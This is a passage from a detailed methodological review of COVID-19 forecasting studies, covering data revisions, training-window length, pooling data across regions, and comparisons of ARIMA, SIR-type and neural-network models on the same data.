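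The tool reduced the average error of five leading entries in the US forecast hub by about 7% on forecasts from January to June 2021. It improved the hub's own ensemble less, by 5.3% at two weeks and 4.4% at four. Partial versions of the tool did much worse. For the ensemble, a version that used only past predictions raised the error by about 2%, and one that used only revisions lowered it by about 1%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on accounting for both how the data change and how a particular model responds to them.

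The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Kamarthi and colleagues state that they scored against data from February 2021, but the test ran until June, so it is unclear which death counts they used for the later months. Deaths were also a relatively easy target, since their first published values differed from the final ones by only about 5% on average, whereas the average difference was 32% or more for half of the 21 series. The gain could be larger or smaller for cases and hospital admissions.

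Forecasts weren't always less accurate when revisions were larger. One of the hub's SIR-type models predicted the final death counts more accurately when the revisions were larger. Kamarthi and colleagues suspect that COVID-19 revisions were more complicated than those for flu. Offsetting errors could also produce this pattern, for example when a model that tends to predict too high starts from counts that are too low.

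Kamarthi and colleagues also found that forecasts looked more accurate than they were when evaluators scored them early. The average error was 9.6 deaths smaller against the first published death counts than against the final counts, and nearly 23 smaller in Texas. This is probably because models trained on incomplete counts tend to make low predictions, which are close to the incomplete first reports. The researchers' tool roughly halved this difference by estimating the final counts in advance, though evaluators who can wait a few weeks for those counts don't need the estimate.

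For backtests, using a dated archive such as Reinhart and colleagues' database is simpler and more reliable than any statistical correction. It removes the 8–10% exaggeration of accuracy that McDonald and colleagues measured. An archive doesn't improve the forecasts themselves, except through tools such as Delphi-RF and Back2Future that must be trained on one. Archiving has to start early because many of the original sources keep no convenient public record of their revisions.

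### The missing record for January to May 2020

None of these experiments covers the first months of the pandemic, when modellers published many of the predictions that later became notorious. Delphi began collecting its data in April 2020, and McDonald and colleagues could not start forecasting until June, when their newest data series had enough history. It is therefore unknown how much revisions worsened the average forecast in March 2020, which kinds of model lost the most accuracy, or how much a backtest on today's version of the data overstates their accuracy.

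Revisions may have affected early forecasts more than those made in the second half of the year, because reporting systems were new and under strain and many teams fitted a single short series. But cumulative totals dated by announcement were also common, and late reports leave no gap at the end of such a series. For forecasts based on these totals, changes in testing and case definitions may have mattered more than backfill.

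The correction tools couldn't have helped much at that stage. Back2Future needed about six weeks of revision history before its gains levelled off. Delphi-RF, with a 180-day window, would have needed 194 days of data for a series like the Massachusetts case counts and 240 for insurance claims. Even if someone had saved every version of the data from 1 January 2020 onwards, Delphi-RF's first estimates would have come in mid-July for the case counts and late August for the claims. A shorter window would have allowed an earlier start but produced rougher estimates.

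Ordinary revisions of the size seen later in 2020 can't explain the largest early misses, such as the more than fivefold overestimate for Algeria, because the measured effect of revisions was only about a tenth of the score. But revisions could have been the main source of error in a forecast made one week ahead from a handful of recent counts. It may still be possible to check this for early papers that printed the daily counts they used, since those tables show the data as they stood at the time. A researcher could refit the model to the final counts for the same days and measure the difference.

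## Experiments on how much past data to use

Modellers used short training windows for two reasons. In March 2020 many had only ten days of counts because the local epidemic had just begun. By December 2020 they had most of a year of counts, but some fitted their models only to the last few weeks because behaviour, testing and restrictions had changed since the summer.

A training window can be short because forecasters dropped older data or because the epidemic has only just begun, and results from one situation don't carry over to the other. Researchers can test whether dropping old data helps by making several forecasts on the same date with windows of different lengths. They can't do this for a ten-day-old epidemic, which has no older data to include, so they compare early forecasts with later ones, and much besides the amount of data changes between those dates. Gnanvi and colleagues'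 review mixed the two situations and found no significant link between window length and accuracy for case forecasts.

### When little data exists yet

Gordeev, Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19*, reran forecasts for 253 regions with data from 22 January to 22 June 2020. For each day, they refitted two models to the counts up to that date and forecast cumulative confirmed cases 7 and 28 days later. One was SEIRD, an SEIR model that also counts deaths, with six values to fit in each region. The other, which they call a power-growth model, projects a region's recent growth forward at a gradually slowing rate. Their baseline forecast was no change in the total.

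| When they made the forecast | Typical error factor, 7 days ahead | Typical error factor, 28 days ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early March 2020 | 3.7 | 148 |
| Middle to end of March | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| End of the test | 1.1–1.2 | 1.6 |

The error factors are the root mean squared errors that Gordeev and colleagues report, converted from logarithms as for Kriston's forecasts. The error factors cover only regions with at least 100 cases. A forecast with an error factor of 148 is useless, since if it predicts 1,000 cases, the actual number could be 148,000 or 7.

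Much of the improvement in the table may reflect slower growth in the totals, although Gordeev and colleagues attribute the high early errors to limited data. The baseline uses only the latest count, yet its error also fell over the same months. If a total grows at 0.2 per day, assuming no change for a week gives an error factor of 4.1, compared with 1.15 at 0.02 per day. For a model that always predicted half the true growth rate, the factor would fall from 2.0 to 1.07 without any improvement in the model.

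Their breakdown by number of cases is more informative because it compares the models with the baseline at each stage. At 28 days, SEIRD did worse than assuming no change in regions with very few cases. Once a region had 1,000 cases, the forecasts were clearly better than the baseline and kept improving.

The power-growth model improved steadily from the start, perhaps because it needed less data from each region. It used a default growth rate for regions below a minimum number of cases, and its other settings came from all regions together. SEIRD's six values were fitted to each region's data alone. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using data from other regions.

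The backtest probably also slightly overstates the accuracy of both models. Gordeev and colleagues don't describe using the data as they stood on each forecast date. When a total stayed the same for two days and then jumped, they replaced the repeated value with the average of its neighbours, so some inputs contained information from the following day.

In a smaller study of Canada, it is also hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a later forecast date. In *COVID-19 infected cases in Canada*, Bata, Carriveau and colleagues (2022) made eight rounds of two-week forecasts of the cumulative case total between April and July 2020. Their three models were off by about 9–11% with 26 days of data in early April, and by 0.5–1.9% with 49 to 70 days in June and July. They concluded that 7 to 10 weeks of data are enough for an error of 1–2%.

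But each round used only one amount of data, and the later rounds forecast a total that was growing more slowly in percentage terms, so the study can't establish how many weeks of data are enough. A round in early May used 114 days, and its fitted polynomial still missed by 12%. In another round, all three models used the same 40 days and their errors ranged from 0.9% to 14.4%, so the choice of model clearly mattered there.

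### When older data may mislead

Once data are plentiful, a modeller has to weigh precision against relevance. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* describes this trade-off, and its authors settled on a rolling window of 21 days after comparing the accuracy of several lengths. (*Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* also gives a practical reason: over three weeks, a model can treat regional differences as constant, which keeps it simpler.)

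A study of Virginia seems to favour a much shorter window. Lynch and Gore (2021), in *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, made over 200,000 forecasts of cumulative cases from the state's first 46 days, 7 March to 22 April 2020. They ran seven simple methods on the previous 1, 3 or 7 days of data, or on all prior data, to forecast 1, 3 and 7 days ahead. A three-day moving average had the lowest next-day error. The table gives the median error, in cases, of the best method for each amount of data.

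| Days of past data | County, next day | County, 7 days | Whole state, next day | Whole state, 7 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.43 | 31.5 | 325 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.69 | 17.4 | 207 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 2.32 | 69.4 | 312 |
| All | 0.70 | 1.73 | 25.1 | 105 |

For counties, the three-day average only tied with repeating yesterday's total, and using all the data was almost as good. The error of 0.67 cases was small partly because the typical county's total was rising slowly. For the whole state, the three-day window had lost its advantage by a week ahead, the longest horizon in the study. Using all prior days gave half the error at that horizon, and the 95% intervals for the two medians don't overlap.

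The advantage of a short training window would probably shrink further over several weeks. A next-day forecast depends mainly on the current level, which three days of counts supply, but a three-week forecast depends mostly on growth. If a total grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per day, a forecast of no change is about 10% too low the next day and 88% too low after three weeks. Three days of counts are too few to give a usable growth rate, because with the 20% noise assumed earlier, the fitted rate leaves two-week growth uncertain by a factor of nearly 50 in each direction. Lynch and Gore warn against drawing conclusions beyond seven days.

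There is also reason to doubt the short-range ranking. According to the companion paper, Lynch and Gore (2021), *Application of one-, three-, and seven-day forecasts during early onset*, the forecasting program skipped any date without enough history, so it couldn't test a seven-day window in a county's first week, when totals and errors were smallest. This may explain why the seven-day window looks worse than both the three-day window and using all past data.

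The moving average's success is also odd. Cumulative totals almost never fall, so the average of the last three is almost never higher than the latest one. When totals are rising, forecasting with that average should be at least as inaccurate as repeating the latest total. Yet for forecasts three days ahead, Lynch and Gore report a median county error of 0.76 for the moving average and 1.30 for repeating the latest total. The two figures may cover different dates, or the software may have computed something other than an unweighted average. The result is therefore weak evidence for a three-day window, even at the horizons they tested.

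### How much the window matters compared with the model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, tried to rank the modeller's choices by importance. They forecast daily cases and deaths in California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii, and varied one choice at a time:

- The model was a seasonal ARIMA model, an SEIR model with added states for hospital care, critical care and death, or a neural network that looks for similar patterns in other regions.
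- The training data began on 15 December 2020, 200 days before the forecast, or with the state's first case.
- The settings were those within each model, such as the number of past values in ARIMA.

For forecasts of cases seven days ahead, choosing the best model improved the accuracy score by 27%, choosing the best training length by 22% and choosing the best settings by 16%. At 28 days, the gains were 28%, 16% and 10%. Model choice also mattered most for deaths and on the other error measures.

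Zhao and colleagues calculated these percentage gains in hindsight. They held back one final period per state, 9–15 May 2021 for the seven-day forecasts, and measured how much better the best option did on it. A forecaster has to choose before seeing the outcome and would capture only part of the gain. With a single test week, the best option may also have done best by chance.

The study also did not test any short training windows. Its shortest training sets contained 145 days for the seven-day forecasts and 124 days for the 28-day forecasts, so the 22% gain from training length came from comparing long windows with each other.

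Part of that gain may come from how Zhao and colleagues set up their SEIR model, which was also their reference model. They started every training period with one infected person and nobody immune. This assumption is reasonable for a state's first case but badly wrong for 15 December 2020, when the virus had been spreading in California for almost a year. Moving the start date therefore changed both the amount of data and how wrong the assumption was. They also fitted the model mainly to the most recent 21 days, which limited how much the older counts could contribute.

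One set of results looks like a copying error. The study reports both improvement and variation, the gap between the best and worst score for each choice. For seven-day case forecasts, the accuracy figures for the two measures are identical to two decimals (27.38, 21.98 and 15.71). The reference model ranked second of the three, so the gap from best to worst should be larger than the gap from best to reference. The ranking of the choices doesn't depend on those figures alone, since the improvements in mean absolute error were 29%, 22% and 20%. But the lead of training length over settings is too small to rely on after one test week.

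### Two years of tests in Cyprus

"Amount of past data" can also refer to two quantities within one model. The look-back is the number of recent days used as input for each forecast. The training window determines how many past examples the modeller uses to fit the model. For example, a modeller can fit a model with a seven-day look-back to examples from a whole year.

Stylianides, Malialis and Kolios (2023), in *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases*, varied the two separately with Cypriot data from October 2020 to October 2022. They updated a small neural network every day. For forecasts of the next seven days, look-backs of 7, 14 and 30 days gave mean errors of 342, 378 and 351 cases a day. These differences are too small to interpret, because the same network's mean error varied by about 40 cases a day between repeated runs. A simple ARIMA model did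 best with 30 days.

The number of stored examples made a larger difference, but its effect was opposite in two versions of the test. One version used raw daily counts to forecast the next 14 days. The other used 20 summary features, such as vaccination figures and the strictness of school closures, to forecast the next seven days.

| Past examples stored for training | Mean error with raw counts (cases a day) | Mean error with summary features (cases a day) |
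|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 524 | 285 |
| 30 | 570 | 514 |
| 90 | 506 | 623 |
| 180 | 429 | 703 |
| 360 | 419 | 651 |

With raw counts, storing about a year of examples cut the error by a fifth. With summary features, storing more than the latest example roughly doubled it or worse. Perhaps the link between vaccination or restrictions and later cases changed faster than the shape of a wave did, so old examples became misleading. Stylianides and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the two versions also differ in horizon and look-back. (Storing one example doesn't erase the past, because the network keeps the weights it has already learned.)

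Regular updating improved the forecasts in every comparison. A network trained on one month of data and never updated had a mean error of 599 cases a day in its seven-day forecasts, compared with 342 for a network updated daily.

Seasonal flu differs from early COVID-19 because its older data include previous seasons. In a 2026 study of the share of positive flu tests, *Generalized additive model integrating multi-source data for short-term influenza forecasting in Shenzhen*, accuracy rose with longer training windows. The $R^2$ was 0.49–0.66 with 28 weeks of data, 0.58–0.78 with 52 and 0.74–0.85 with 78. COVID-19 forecasters in 2020 had no earlier season to include, so a preference for long windows in flu forecasting doesn't apply to them.

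### Borrowing data from other places

Pooling data from many places can make it easier to train a model on recent data and still have enough of it. By combining 306 US regions, McDonald and colleagues got 6,426 training samples from their 21-day window. Their simplest model needs only four numbers, a constant and three weights, for each point of the forecast distribution. They found that penalising large weights, a standard protection against overfitting, generally didn't help, probably because there was so much data for so few numbers.

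The model uses the same weights for every region. These are fitted to pooled data, so they reflect how much of a recent rise usually continues, and they are applied to each region's own recent rates, which give the current level and direction. On any date some regions are rising and others falling, so three weeks of pooled data can contain more variety than several months from one place. Using cases per 100,000 people makes large and small regions comparable. McDonald and colleagues credit the combination of a short window, pooling and case rates, along with their fitting method, for results close to those of the top models in the US forecast hub.

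The 6,426 samples contain less information than their number suggests. Each is a seven-day average that shares six days with the next one, and neighbouring regions often rise and fall together. If the errors of any two regions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $L$ regions are worth only

$$\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 306 regions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is fewer than ten. Even ten independent regions would cut the standard error of a shared weight by about two-thirds, though, which is as much as doubling the window does for a fitted growth rate.

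Pooling can't protect a model from a change that affects every place at once, such as a new variant or a national lockdown. It also doesn't correct an incomplete latest count for a region. McDonald and colleagues found that their central forecasts tended to be too low when cases were rising and too high when they were falling.

Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026) tested pooling directly in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*. They forecast daily cases in Cyprus one to seven days ahead with models trained either on Cyprus alone or on many European countries. Both XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a Transformer, a type of neural network, received the latest 14 days of data as input. The table gives mean errors in cases per day. The last column gives the error for the best of three simple rules, such as repeating last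 week's average.

| Test period | XGBoost, Cyprus only | XGBoost, pooled | Transformer, Cyprus only | Transformer, pooled | Best simple rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Includes half of the largest wave and the final wave | 461 | 361 | 487 | 370 | 445 |
| Low activity | 53 | 40 | 62 | 43 | 47 |
| Last part of the data | 153 | 116 | 176 | 122 | 155 |

Pooling cut the error by 22–31%. The learning models had lower errors than the simple rule in every comparison with pooling, but in only one of six without it, and then by 1%. In the first test period, XGBoost's improvement came entirely from the waves, where pooling reduced its error from 688 to 512. In calmer weeks its error rose slightly, from 137 to 146.

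The best look-back also changed. In the same test period, XGBoost did best with 7 days of input when trained on Cyprus alone and with 14 when trained on the pooled data, apparently because more examples let it make use of the extra week. Data from countries whose case curves had little correlation with Cyprus's also helped, which suggests that a model can learn the shape of a wave from places where it came at a different time.

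The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Komodromos and colleagues spread weekly totals evenly over the preceding days, so the models sometimes used counts that had not yet been published. They also tested only one target country, and their training data began in October 2020, after much of Europe had been through a wave. *Flusion* (2024) offers some support from another disease. It attributes a flu model's strong results mainly to joint training on several locations and data sources, although that model relied on a long history of flu seasons.

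Early in 2020, few places had outbreaks advanced enough to help forecast others. *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers* (2020), published in April, matched places by how far their epidemics had progressed instead of by calendar date, so that it could use data from places further ahead to forecast those behind. It used a rolling window of 28 days and gave extra weight to the last four. The method assumes that latecomers will follow a similar path. Kriston's forecasts, which also used data from other regions, went badly wrong where that assumption failed, as in Bangladesh.

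### Ten, thirty or a hundred days of data

With ten days of counts from one place, a forecaster can reasonably predict the next few days from the latest level and recent growth. Gordeev and colleagues' results are evidence against fitting a separate SEIRD model at this stage, at least while cases are few. A better starting point is the growth rate from places further along in their epidemics, with wide prediction intervals because the new place may differ.

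Thirty days of data allow a training window of two or three weeks, but leave almost none to test whether that length is right. A backtest with a 21-day window and a seven-day horizon has only three possible forecast dates, on consecutive days. With a four-week horizon, it has none. The forecaster therefore has to choose the window length based on experience elsewhere, and pooling is the best-supported way to make a short window work.

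McDonald and colleagues' model would still have too little data to train on, despite its 21-day window. It also needs the rates from 14 days earlier and outcomes at least seven days later, each averaged over a week. In total, it needs about seven weeks of history to forecast 7 days ahead and about two months to forecast 21 days ahead.

With a hundred days of data, the same seven-day backtest has 73 forecast dates, covering about ten separate weeks. The forecaster can compare training windows on local data, and should use the actual model and inputs, because the best window in Cyprus changed with both. At a four-week horizon, the backtest has 52 forecast dates, covering fewer than two separate four-week periods. If the hundred days contain only one wave, the best-scoring window may have scored well only because it suited that wave.

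## Comparisons of ARIMA, SIR-type and learning models on the same data

Studies that ran several kinds of model on the same COVID-19 counts disagree about which kind is best. One reason is that a model, like a training window, can score best simply because it suited the one wave in the test.

A fair comparison tests every model on the same forecast dates, places and horizons, with the same data vintage on each date. It includes a simple baseline and covers many forecast dates during rises, peaks and declines. Modellers must choose each model's settings before they see the test period, because otherwise the most adjustable model benefits most from hindsight.

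*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) sets out a strict version of these rules, in which modellers choose the settings on an earlier stretch of data, freeze them, and compare two models only on targets that both predicted. Without the last rule, a team could improve its average by skipping weeks that are hard to predict. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* shows how to handle data vintages by comparing a mechanistic model's original intensive-care forecasts from 2021 with forecasts from a combination of ARIMA and exponential smoothing that received only the data available when the original forecasts were made.

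### Italian hospitals in October 2020

*Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models* (Perone, 2021) used 236 daily counts of COVID-19 patients in Italian hospitals, up to 13 October 2020, to forecast the next 30 days. It tested ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a small neural network that takes recent counts as input, and TBATS, a smoothing method for complex seasonal patterns. It also tested all 11 ways of averaging two or more of these models.

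Perone concluded that the hybrid models generally did better than the single models. The hybrids beat their component models in 98 of 112 comparisons for ordinary wards and 81 of 112 for intensive care. But these scores appear to measure how closely the models fitted past data. He compared the forecasts with the outcome only in graphs.

In Perone's intensive-care results, a model's fit to past data was a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecast. The neural network and its hybrid with ARIMA had almost the same average error on past data (11.6 and 11.5 patients), but their forecasts for 12 November were 1,985 and 3,270 patients. The network had the second-lowest error of all 15 models, yet Perone names it as one of three whose forecasts followed a different trend from the actual numbers.

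He also reports that every model did far better than a no-change forecast. For ordinary wards, the network's error was 6% of the no-change error, which implies a no-change error of about 1,800 patients. The count could plausibly change that much on average over a week, but not over a day. So the software probably used the count from seven days earlier as its no-change forecast, while the models could use the previous day's count.

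The best forecasts gave warning of the increase, predicting that the number of patients would double in 10 days and triple in about 20. But the test used only one forecast date, in the middle of a steep rise, which favours any model that extends growth. A date just before the peak could have reversed the ranking. *Prediction of global omicron pandemic using ARIMA, MLR, and Prophet models* has a similar weakness, as it ranks ARIMA above regression and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, from a single global series with 102 usable days.

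### An LSTM against "tomorrow as today"

Zavertyaev, Moloshnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of COVID-19 evolution models for different forecast horizons*, tested forecasts for many more dates and places. They forecast the total number of new cases over the next 14, 28 and 42 days in US states and Russian regions, from July 2020 to May 2022. Their baseline, "tomorrow as today", multiplies the last day's count by the number of days ahead. They compared it with exponential smoothing and four versions of an LSTM, which differed in how they split the input and whether they were trained on data from one country or both.

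| Country and horizon | Tomorrow as today | Exponential smoothing | Four LSTM versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US, 14 days | 60% | 45% | 35–41% |
| US, 28 days | 72% | 53% | 44–50% |
| US, 42 days | 87% | 62% | 56–103% |
| Russia, 14 days | 20% | 19% | 25–32% |
| Russia, 28 days | 33% | 32% | 30–39% |
| Russia, 42 days | 46% | 48% | 41–53% |

The figures are mean absolute percentage errors. Zavertyaev and colleagues say in their abstract that the simple methods are more accurate up to 28 days and the LSTM is more accurate beyond that. This fits the Russian results, but in the US every LSTM version beat both simple methods at 14 and 28 days. At 42 days, one version did worse than the baseline.

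The US baseline was probably weak because it used a single day's count. Many states reported few or no cases at weekends, so a forecast based on a Sunday count could be far too low and one based on Monday's backlog far too high. A seven-day average would have been a stronger baseline.

The networks also did better with more training data. In the first test period, from late July to early December 2020, they were trained only on the first months of the pandemic, and none beat "tomorrow as today" in either country. In the period from late August 2021 to early January 2022, all four beat both simple methods in both countries.

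The test has two faults that could favour the LSTM. Zavertyaev and colleagues tuned its settings on Moscow data from one of the test periods, and they seem to have used case series downloaded in 2022 rather than the data available at the time of each forecast. They also compared their best US version with the US forecast hub's baseline over nine weeks in winter 2020–21. The average error was 29.8% for the network and 30.3% for the baseline. Without the last week, the baseline had the lower error, at 26.3% compared with 30.8% for the network.

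### Simple rules on the first six months of global cases

A 2026 rolling evaluation used worldwide daily cases from 22 January to 27 July 2020, when most of the notorious forecasts appeared, and forecast 1, 3, 7 and 14 days ahead from many dates. Drift, which adds the average past change to the latest count, was the most accurate method at 1, 7 and 14 days. At 3 days, repeating the count from the same weekday a week earlier was most accurate.

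ARIMA was competitive at short horizons, but exponential smoothing did better than it at 7 and 14 days. Prophet's point forecasts were poor, and its intervals contained most outcomes mainly because they were very wide. The ranking was broadly the same with other training windows.

This is good evidence that simple rules were hard to beat on global cases, but the result may not hold for a single country. The global count combines many epidemics at different stages, so growth in one place often hides a turn in another. The drift method suits such a series, but it would have done badly in a country whose cases peaked in April.

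### Four numbers and a quantile

The simplest model of McDonald and colleagues, which uses only past case rates, is an autoregression. For a given horizon, it predicts each point of the forecast distribution from the current rate $y_t$ and the rates one and two weeks earlier:

$$\hat q_\tau = a_\tau + b_{\tau,0}\,y_t + b_{\tau,1}\,y_{t-7} + b_{\tau,2}\,y_{t-14}$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability that the outcome falls below $\hat q_\tau$, so $\tau = 0.5$ gives the median. Quantile regression chooses the constant and the three weights to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all places and the 21 days of training data:

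$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat q) & \text{if } y \ge \hat q\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat q-y) & \text{if } y < \hat q\end{cases}$$

The loss function penalises errors in both directions equally for the median, but for the 97.5% quantile it penalises each case of under-prediction 39 times as heavily as each case of over-prediction. Fitting therefore raises the 97.5% prediction until only about 2.5% of the training outcomes exceed it. Repeating the fit for seven quantile levels $\tau$ gives a median and three intervals.

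Suppose the weights for the median one week ahead are 1.4, −0.4 and 0, with a constant of 0. In a region where the rate has risen from 15 to 20 in the past week, the forecast is $1.4\times20-0.4\times15=22$. Where it has fallen from 20 to 15, the forecast is 13. Each forecast equals the current rate plus 40% of the past week's change.

A reviewer asked McDonald and colleagues why they had based their study on this model instead of an SIR-type model. They responded by comparing their model with those in the US forecast hub. They refitted it to state-level data, converted its rates to weekly counts, and dropped teams with less than six weeks of forecasts. They then scored only the tasks that all the remaining forecasters had completed.

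The autoregression was competitive with the hub's top models and beat its ensemble at the shorter horizons. The result held with both the usual average of the WIS and a geometric mean, so a few extreme errors don't explain it.

The comparison by McDonald and colleagues is one of the fairest available, because it uses vintage data, shared tasks, a baseline and about half a year of forecast dates. But they ran their forecasts after the outcomes were known and could have abandoned a design that performed badly, whereas the hub's teams had to submit their forecasts beforehand and could not withdraw them.

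The model probably did well because it avoids several problems that SIR-type models have. It predicts reported cases from earlier reported cases, so it doesn't need estimates of the share of infections detected, the infectious period or the number of susceptible people, which early data couldn't determine. Its intervals are based on how widely outcomes varied in recent weeks, so they include the effects of backlogs and erratic testing. SIR-type intervals that reflect only uncertainty about $\beta$ and $\gamma$ omit those effects.

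The model is also trained on the score later used to evaluate it, unlike a model fitted to past counts by least squares. Adding up the loss for all the quantiles and dividing by $K+\tfrac12$ gives exactly the WIS.

All six of McDonald and colleagues' models beat the flat-line baseline by a wide margin when cases were rising, but did less well relative to it when cases were falling. The plain autoregression did worst during these declines.

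### What an SIR-type model can add

An SIR-type model should help when the forecaster knows about a change that doesn't yet show in the data. In the basic equations, infections grow at rate $\beta S/N-\gamma$. With $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.2$, growth falls from 0.12 to 0.04 per day if the susceptible share drops from 80% to 60%. If a vaccination campaign is about to cause that drop, the forecaster can include it in the equations in advance. An autoregression can respond only once reported cases slow down.

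Modellers can represent a lockdown similarly, by lowering $\beta$ on the day it starts, but they need to know how much to lower it. In March 2020 nobody had measured the effect of a lockdown on this virus, vaccines didn't exist, and nearly everyone was still susceptible. SIR-type models therefore had fewer advantages in the first wave than in 2021, when estimates of immunity and of the effects of restrictions were available.

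*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) tested 14 models on 324 simulated epidemics. The epidemics came from Covasim, a program that simulates individual people and their contacts, and differed in the severity of the disease and how much people moved around. Every 20 days, each model forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead.

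The table gives the average WIS rank for five of the models, on a scale from 0 (always best) to 1 (always worst). "High" transmission means a reproduction number from 1.2 to 3, and "minimal" means below 0.5.

| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 14 days, high transmission | 14 days, minimal transmission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoregression on patients, infections and mobility | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
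| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Best SIR model with a hospital state | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| SEIR with mobility | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the last seven days | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

All the SIR-type models ranked better at 14 days than at 7, and all the ARIMA-type models ranked worse. The SEIR model with mobility was the best of the 14 models when transmission was minimal, but seven others beat it when transmission was high.

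The first model in the table had an unrealistic advantage because it received the simulated number of new infections every day. Béchade and colleagues found that its accuracy fell steadily as they supplied the infection and mobility data less often. With weekly or less frequent data they prefer the SEIR model, which assumes a 21-day delay from infection to hospital, so even its 14-day forecasts depend mainly on infections that have already happened.

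The comparison between ARIMA and the best SIR model is more direct, since both used only hospital counts. ARIMA was slightly more accurate at 7 days, and the SIR model was very slightly more accurate at 14. But the simulation favoured the SIR model. The modellers gave it the population size, the date of the first infection and the correct average hospital stay, none of which they would have known for certain with real data from March 2020. The simulated data also had no reporting delays.

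Béchade and colleagues also used real Swedish hospital data from 2020, but they report results only for ARIMA, the larger autoregression and two ensembles. Both ensembles beat both single models. These results don't show how an SIR-type model would have ranked.

Evidence from real COVID-19 counts is less favourable to SIR-type models. A 2023 comparison of short-term forecasts found that statistical time-series models were on average at least as accurate as mechanistic ones and captured volatility better, and concluded that assumptions about disease dynamics did not improve these forecasts. Mechanistic models are still needed to predict effects that can't be estimated from past counts, such as those of a new vaccine.

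### Learning models in the 2026 benchmarks

Three large benchmarks from April and May 2026 tested newer learning models, and two of them reached nearly opposite conclusions about the simplest baseline.

In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) assembled 11 datasets, ten from the COVID-19 pandemic and one on flu. They tested 11 neural networks that use data from neighbouring regions, along with ARIMA, a simple linear network and a forecast that repeats the last observed value. They retrained the models every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations. Every other method beat the last-value forecast less than half the time, at horizons from one day to four weeks.

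*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19. Repeating the last observed value gave the highest median error at every horizon. The best models were Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2. Both are pretrained on huge collections of time series, so they can forecast a new series without further training.

The two benchmarks differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Panja and colleagues describe a test with a fixed starting point, so each dataset seems to supply only one forecast date per horizon. If that date is a Sunday with almost no reported cases, repeating the last value forecasts almost no cases for the whole month. Lyu and colleagues average over hundreds of starting dates. Some of their series are also seven-day averages, which makes repeating the last value a much stronger baseline. Where counts are often zero, repeating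 a zero is often exactly right, so no model can do better on those days.

Lyu and colleagues also trained their networks on very little data. With a 12-day input and a 28-day forecast, a 100-day window contains only 61 overlapping examples per region, and they reserved part of the window for validation. Komodromos and colleagues likewise note that national series are often too short for deep networks and make overfitting more likely.

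The networks improved somewhat when given knowledge of epidemics, such as weekday effects, SIR equations and a rule to ignore zeros and outliers during training. The best combination of these additions for each network and dataset cut the error by 9% on average, but this figure is optimistic because the combinations were chosen after the results were known. Even with these additions, the networks didn't generally beat a forecast that repeated the last value. An AI agent that rewrote forecasting code for 24 hours, much as Google's ERA does, produced a model that beat this forecast on six of the 11 datasets. The agent tried over 250 ways of using neighbouring regions, but none accounted for the gain.

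In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided a century of surveillance data into 10,799 separate outbreaks of 13 diseases and forecast one to four weeks ahead with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and nine neural networks. Only 1,454 of the outbreaks, about 13%, are COVID-19 outbreaks, so the overall ranking of the models mostly reflects diseases such as polio and measles.

The networks lost less accuracy at longer horizons. From the first week to the fourth, ARIMA's weighted interval score, divided by the outcome, rose from 4.0 to 9.1 and exponential smoothing's from 4.1 to 7.4, while a plain feed-forward network's rose only from 3.4 to 3.5. These scores mean the average penalty was several times the outcome, which suggests that weeks with very few cases dominate the average. The benchmark also has no last-value baseline, so it can't show whether any of the models was worth using.

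Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, regardless of date. A network could therefore train on the Omicron wave in one US state and be tested on the same wave in another, which gives it information that nobody forecasting a new wave has. A better test for early 2020 would train only on outbreaks from before COVID-19, and their collection contains thousands of these.

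Pretrained models raise a similar problem. TimesFM and Chronos-2 were released after most of the COVID-19 data in EpiCastBench had been published, so their training data may have included some of it. Even if the training data didn't include the test series, it could have included other series from the pandemic.

All three benchmarks appear to use later versions of the data, truncated at each forecast date. No model is therefore tested on the errors that the latest counts contained at the time, which may favour models that rely most on the latest value. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* addresses this by treating each published version of a count as the true value plus an error that shrinks as the count gets older. It also requires every model in a comparison to start from the same archived version of the data.

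### Before the peak

The case for simple methods is stronger early in an epidemic. In IDOBE, exponential smoothing was the most accurate model before the peak, and a Transformer network was the most accurate after it. The LSTM of Zavertyaev and colleagues was less accurate than simply repeating today's value for tomorrow while it had only the first months of data. In the simulated epidemics, ARIMA-type models generally ranked better when transmission was high.

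A forecaster can't use the IDOBE result directly, because nobody knows at the time whether the peak has passed. If simple smoothing is better before the peak and a neural network is better after it, choosing between them requires predicting the peak, which is the hardest thing to predict.

The benchmarks also differ on whether models can beat a forecast that repeats the last value when cases are rising. In Lyu and colleagues' outbreak periods, almost none did, and all the methods predicted too few cases. McDonald and colleagues' models beat it easily during rises. Their seven-day averages removed the weekday noise, and pooling gave them plenty of data to fit a few weights. A large network trained on a short history is more likely to learn that most weeks resemble the one before.

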